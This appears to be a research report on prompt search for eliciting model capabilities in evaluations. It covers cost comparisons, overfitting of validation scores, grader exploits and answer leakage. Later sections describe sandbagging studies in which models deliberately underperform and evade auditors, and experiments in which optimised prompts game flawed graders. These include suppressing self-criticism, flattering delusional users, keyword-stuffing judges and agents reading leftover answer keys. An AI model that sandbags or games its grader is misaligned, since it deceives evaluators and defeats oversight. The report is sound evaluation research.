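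In a new prompt, the researchers told the agent that a nearly perfect score was possible and advised it to try very different ideas and run controlled comparisons. They also changed the scaffold to use a handoff. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the scaffold closed that agent and started a fresh copy in the same workspace, with the saved prompt, the earlier results and a summary from the previous agent.

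Fulcrum separates the gain into efficiency, meaning how much the agent improves per label, and propensity, meaning how many labels it uses before it stops. With a budget of 10,000 labels, both contributed. The unassisted agent stopped after about 2,600 labels on average, while the improved one used 9,800 and also learned faster from each. Fulcrum gives no percentage for each effect, but with a budget of 100 labels, most of the gain must have come from efficiency, because agents already used nearly all 100 by default and elicitation still roughly doubled the score.

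Scaffolds that frequently cleared the agent's context made better use of labels, but the agent thought longer about each result. In the experiments with 1,000 labels, these scaffolds used about 2.4 times as many of the agent's own tokens as the improved prompt alone.

Simply demanding more effort worked badly. When the scaffold responded to every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached its limit or run out of ideas, and on average it left more than half its labels unused. When it had to use 95% of its labels before finishing, it wasted many of them retesting the same prompts in large batches.

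With a budget of 1,000 labels, the single sentence about what was achievable raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5.5 from 0.13 to 0.41. Fulcrum knew that high scores were possible on this task, whereas someone testing for a dangerous capability often doesn't know whether the model can succeed. Trying a prompt that tells the model the task is solvable still costs almost nothing. The study covers only one type of task with five judges, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

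### What the same money buys elsewhere

A 250-call search on AISI's cyber tasks would cost about $2,500. The evaluator could instead spend that money on letting each attempt run longer. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on these tasks by about the same number of percentage points, and that roughly 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI reports that in the later experiments, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. This time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

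No published prompt search comes close to that effect on agents. But the benefit depends on the task. On the medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting left an agent's accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Another option is to give the agent more attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 65% in ten. One success may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a working exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line. Letting the model submit again within one attempt improved results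 on all five benchmarks where they studied it.

Most of the cost of building a better scaffold is staff time. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000, more than twice as much as the search. Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can be worth the expense. Kapoor and colleagues found that they beat a general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on the bug-fixing tasks. But they usually cost more to run, which adds to the cost of every later test.

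METR's 2024 study of post-training enhancements (improvements to a model after its initial training) is an early attempt to measure several of these methods together. METR tested GPT-4 agents on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's own fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights with further training, raised the success rate by 26 points, from about 5% to about 30%. METR then improved the prompting and tools and added a reward model, a version of GPT-4 trained to rate possible actions. The agent proposed eight actions at each step and took the highest-rated one. Together, METR's changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

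People rated 8,947 actions to train the reward model, which would cost about $22,000 at one minute per rating and $150 an hour. Running the model also roughly doubled the number of tokens. That would add as much as $2,500 to every later evaluation with 250 attempts at $10 each, whereas a prompt search costs that much only once.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was far weaker than today's agents and METR gave each attempt only 500,000 tokens. METR had spent only a day or two prompting the base model, which performed poorly, so the 26-point gain may overstate the effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning. Still, two widely used open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so an evaluator who changes the prompt or scaffold should always test the original too.

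The table compares the options for an evaluation with 250 attempts at $10 each. The staff costs assume $150 an hour.

| Method | Cost before the evaluation | Added to each evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search with 250 attempts | $2,500 | About $9–90 for a longer prompt |
| Double the token limit | None | Up to about $2,500 |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | None | $2,500 |
| One week of work on the scaffold | $6,000, plus test runs | Depends on the scaffold |
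| Reward model like METR's | About $22,000, plus training | About $2,500 |

The search is the cheapest of these options over several evaluations, as long as the same prompt keeps working. For a single evaluation, it costs about the same as doubling the token limit, which is supported by much better evidence on cyber tasks. An evaluator with $2,500 to spend should therefore first check whether the success rate is still rising when the attempts run out of tokens.

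## Can a score from an optimised prompt be trusted?

The validation score of a winning prompt is usually too high, because the program picked the prompt for that score. An evaluator can correct this with a separate test set. It is harder to tell whether a higher score reflects ability or a quirk of the grader. A failed search also can't prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

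Suppose an evaluator has 20 prompts that are in fact equally good and tests each on its own sample of 100 questions. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they do when a model gets half of them right, each prompt's score has a standard error of 5 points. Some prompts will be lucky with their questions, and the program picks the luckiest. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

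$$1.87 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.093.$$

The winner therefore looks about 9 points better than it is.

Testing all 20 prompts on the same 100 questions removes the luck they share, but not the luck specific to each prompt. If the prompts' results have a correlation of 0.6, the remaining luck has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{1-0.6} \approx 3.2$ points, and the winner's score is still about 6 points too high. Reducing that excess to one point would take about 3,500 questions.

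The error is smaller when some prompts really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and each prompt's own luck has a standard deviation of $e$, the best-scoring of $K$ prompts is overrated on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

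where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables (1.87 for 20 prompts). With $s=0$ this gives the 6 points above. With $s=5$ points it gives about 3. The formula covers a single choice on fresh questions, whereas most searches reuse the same validation set round after round.

### How far validation scores overshoot

Hu and Tang measured the error in validation scores by keeping 600 questions out of every search. They ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B as the subject model and only 16 validation questions. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions by topic, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, while the score on the held-out questions rose by about one point.

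*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations, using 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks. The gap was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, which averages results over 17 rewritten prompts.

| Search | Validation examples | Gain on validation set | Gain on new examples |
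|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, TREC, from an optimised prompt | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77, from an optimised prompt | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, research agent | 24 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| RFDPO, average of 17 prompts | 14–32 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most to an evaluator who already has a good prompt. In both, little improvement was possible, so nearly all of the reported gain was luck.

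With 256 validation questions, the two gains in the first three rows differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't help GEPA find much better prompts, because a small set left more of the budget for trying new ones. With 2,250 calls on TREC, GEPA's true gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. An evaluator using GEPA can therefore search with a small validation set, as long as the reported score comes from separate questions. MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set on TREC, gaining 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

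Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not remove the need for a test set. Hu and Tang tried accepting a new prompt in their own search loops on TREC only if the improvement was statistically significant. The final prompts gained 7 to 12 points less than when the loops kept any prompt that scored higher.

Test scores can mislead too if the evaluator tries many prompts on the test set and reports the best. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the gain from the best of 36 prompts with the gain expected from chance alone. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best prompt gained 1.9 points on the group of examples where the model did worst, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance figure, so at least part of it was real.

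Even a correctly measured average can hide large changes in which questions a model answers correctly. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* describes a legal classification task with 49 test questions, where the optimised prompt corrected eight wrong answers but made nine correct answers wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the prompt had almost no effect.

### What the final test costs

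Hu and Tang tested the original and final prompts from their loops on 64 questions that the search had never used. This retest took 128 calls, a tenth as many as the search used to test candidates. The retest removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The table prices two such tests, using GPT-6.1 Sol's rates and token counts from the earlier worked example and $10 per agent attempt.

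| | Short answers | Long reasoning | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with 250 calls | about $1 | $21 | $2,500 |
| Both prompts on 64 examples | $0.27 | $10 | $1,280 |
| Both prompts on 400 examples | $1.68 | $65 | $8,000 |

For long reasoning and agent tasks, the larger test costs about three times as much as the search. For short answers, it costs less than twice as much. The evaluator would have paid for roughly half of the test anyway, to measure the model under one prompt, but the other half should be counted as part of the search's cost. Few agent benchmarks have 400 tasks to spare for the test, so small gains on agent tasks will often remain unproven.

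### Format, instruction following and problem solving

A gain that holds up on new questions can still have little to do with the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The prompts Liu and colleagues printed from BudgetAPO's runs on Gemma help to show whether a gain reflects that ability. The gains in the table, however, are averages over all five of their subject models.

| Benchmark | What the optimised prompt mainly adds | Average gain |
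|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Copy the shortest possible answer and write nothing else | 11.8 points |
| IFBench | Apply each formatting rule to the entire output | 7.2 |
| CollIE | How the checker counts words and punctuation | 6.7 |
| SuperGPQA | Calculate step by step and compare the result with every option | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | Handle unusual cases such as empty inputs | 0.8 |

The HotpotQA gain comes mostly from format, because the grader takes off points for extra words. Better rule-following is a real gain on IFBench and CollIE, but part of the CollIE prompt describes the marking software, such as the fact that it won't count a required word with a comma attached. Only the SuperGPQA and MBPP+ prompts are mainly about how to solve the problem, and they brought the smallest gains.

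An evaluator can check whether a gain in score came from formatting without running the model again, by regrading the seed prompt's answers by hand or with a more lenient grader. If those answers now score as well as the optimised prompt's, the search only fixed the formatting.

Scoring several qualities separately also helps to show what the search improved. In Lumer and colleagues' study, it mainly improved the agent's citations. On 200 of their test tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%, while measures of whether the links worked and whether the sources supported the claims rose by about 9 points each.

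### Prompts that exploit the grader

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible faults in its own answer. The grader read that list, so honest criticism lowered the score, and a prompt could raise the score by discouraging such criticism. In another, half the questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded the model for following the hint. The third task rewarded agreement with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

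The score that GEPA was optimising generally rose, while a second score, which measured what the researchers wanted, fell. But the winning prompts usually described the trick that raised the first score in plain language, and the second score recovered when another language model deleted those instructions. Reading the final prompt is therefore a quick and useful check.

These experiments don't show how often an ordinary search exploits its grader. In most runs, the researchers told the optimiser model to look for exploits, and they told the model that cleaned up the prompts what to remove.

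*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a language model judging written explanations gave high marks for certain keywords. The optimiser exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of those keywords, which raised the marks without improving the explanations.

A test set doesn't catch this kind of exploit if the same judge marks it, so the evaluator needs a different grader for at least part of the test. Lumer and colleagues re-marked 12 of their test tasks with another company's model, and the gain remained. One of the researchers also checked 45 judgements about whether a source supported a claim and agreed with the original judge on 80%. Both samples are small, but the checks cost very little.

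The evaluator should also test the judge on examples not used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

### Answers that leak into the prompt

An optimiser that reads the correct answers can write them into the prompt. In Lumer and colleagues' main search, nearly half the words in the winning prompt came from a list of training questions with their answers and sources.

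Surprisingly, the list of answers did not raise the score. The optimised prompt added 9.0 points on the 24 questions that the optimiser had seen, about the same as the 7.9 points it added on new topics. With the seed prompt, the agent already answered about 92% of those 24 questions correctly, so the list could help little.

Leaks can raise a score much more when the model would otherwise get the answers wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports a check in which accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

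Worked examples can leak answers in the same way, since they put solved questions into the prompt. Removing exact duplicates from the test set isn't enough if several questions come from the same article or use the same trick. Lumer and colleagues kept whole topics together when they divided their data, so no test question shared a source article with a training question. Agents also need to be kept from reading files left over from previous evaluations. In some early runs in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could read such files, including the answer key.

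Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompt without its memorised answers. The remaining general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim, kept about 57% of the gain on 100 tasks. Lumer and colleagues call this a hand-written recipe, but they made it by deleting parts of the optimised prompt. A person could write such rules down, but the test doesn't show that anyone would have thought of them without the search.

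A strong optimiser model can also put its own knowledge into the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest counting an ability as the model's own if it appears under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. By the same standard, if the optimiser writes out the key steps of a chemical procedure that the subject model doesn't know, the score no longer measures the subject model alone. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by using the subject model as its own optimiser, though a weaker optimiser may find fewer improvements.

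### Should every model get the same prompt?

HELM uses the same simple prompts for all models, on the view that a good model shouldn't need special wording. Sharing prompts also avoids the cost of searching for better ones and prevents a company from raising its model's score by outspending its competitors on prompts.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* argues, in contrast, that a score under one fixed prompt can reflect the choice of prompt as much as the model's ability. Better prompts changed some rankings and also the gaps between models' scores. o3 Mini's average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet across all seven benchmarks fell from 6 points under HELM's prompt to 3 when each model used its best prompt, but its lead on GPQA grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

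The researchers picked those best prompts by their test scores, which biases the scores upward. If five equally good prompts were tested on GPQA's 446 questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, the highest score would be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. That is too little to explain o3 Mini's rise from 57.6% to 68.4%, but it could account for many of the smaller gains.

The better approach depends on the purpose of the evaluation, a point also made in the International Network's guidance. A shared prompt suits a buyer who will type ordinary requests, but its scores can badly underestimate what a determined user could get out of a model.

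One compromise is to give every model its own search with the same budget, set in either calls or money. Equal calls can mean very unequal spending, especially as limits like Liu and colleagues' don't count the optimiser or the final test. With equal spending, $20 buys about 245 long-reasoning calls to GPT-6.1 Sol but only 49 to GPT-6 Astra, if both write answers of the same length. For a safety evaluation, equal calls seem fairer, because a search with a small money budget would miss more of the expensive model's ability.

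Another answer is to publish the budget as part of the result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, treat the whole procedure of searching and then using the chosen prompt as the thing to measure. Its expected score with budget $B$ is

$$\theta(B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W_{\text{new}},\hat a(B;D))\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples used in the search, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that the search returns, and $\mu$ is that prompt's score on a new task $W_{\text{new}}$. Calculating this for several budgets shows whether a model's score is still rising when the money runs out.

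The SIREN method is less suitable for measuring a model at its best. It takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. With the default setting, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. SIREN's confidence intervals also don't account for how much the result might change if the search for prompts were run again. In Lumer and colleagues' study, three searches with identical settings improved the test-set score by 7.9, 11.2 and 13.0 points.

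The most useful report would give two test scores for each model, one with a shared chain-of-thought prompt and one with its own optimised prompt. It would also give the number of calls, the total cost including the optimiser, the number of searches and the final prompt. Readers could then compare models under equal conditions and see how much the search added to each score.

### Models that hide what they can do

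A prompt search may fail because the model can't do the task, or because the search never tried the right prompt. The second possibility is especially serious if a model is sandbagging, which means concealing its abilities during an evaluation.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied this in 2024 with password-locked models, which they trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew the hidden ability was there, so they could measure how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password.

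The researchers concentrated on fine-tuning. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Poor solutions recovered less, however many the researchers used. This is a problem if the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the solutions.

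The models were small by today's standards, but the method is still in use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could spot a model that was deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of them sandbaggers. The other team had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

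Fine-tuning was much better at recovering ability. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Even with this method, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. For someone who only wants to know what a model can do, recovering its performance matters more than avoiding false accusations.

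In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues instructed four models to underperform and compared several ways of overcoming the instruction. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The prompting column gives the better result from two methods: adding five worked examples, or writing the start of the model's reply. The last column gives the best result from fine-tuning.

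| Model told to underperform | No elicitation | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning did clearly better than prompting on three models, but prompting did better on Qwen3-32B, where fine-tuning results varied widely between runs. Prompting also did better on two password-locked Mistral models, scoring 58% to fine-tuning's 39% on one and 51% to 21% on the other. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model should therefore try both methods. Many outside evaluators can't fine-tune it because they only have access through a paid interface.

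None of these three studies reports testing an automated prompt search. A search might do better than a few fixed prompts because it can build on partial successes. It would probably struggle to find a password, since a nearly correct password gets the same low score as a completely wrong one, so the optimiser has no partial successes to build on.

### When the score is only a lower bound

If a capability is what a model can do under the best reasonable prompt, a search can only show that the capability is at least as high as the best score it found. For a search that tries a set of prompts $P$ out of all reasonable prompts $R$,

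$$\max_{\pi\in P} S(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi\in R} S(\pi),$$

where $S(\pi)$ is the model's true score under prompt $\pi$. More searching can raise the left-hand side but can't show that it has reached the right. A search that returned the seed prompt because it ran out of calls says even less, since it may not have tested a single new prompt.

The measured score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the test set is clean, the grader rewards the right thing and the prompt doesn't supply the ability. Otherwise, the score may overstate what the model can do on its own. Sampling error also lowers the bound. With a score of 60% on 400 test questions, we can be 95% confident that the true figure is at least about 56%.

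How far the true capability might exceed the bound depends on who could use the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers people who can only send prompts. If someone could steal or download the weights, they could fine-tune the model, and a prompt search gives little evidence of what they would achieve. Better tools, longer attempts and repeated tries can also raise performance without any change to the prompt.

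A failed search is somewhat more reassuring if the same search has found an ability that was known to exist. An evaluator could first run it on a password-locked model, such as those that Taylor and colleagues released publicly. If the search can't recover the hidden ability there, its failure on a new model means little. Even if it can, Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons may be harder to unlock.
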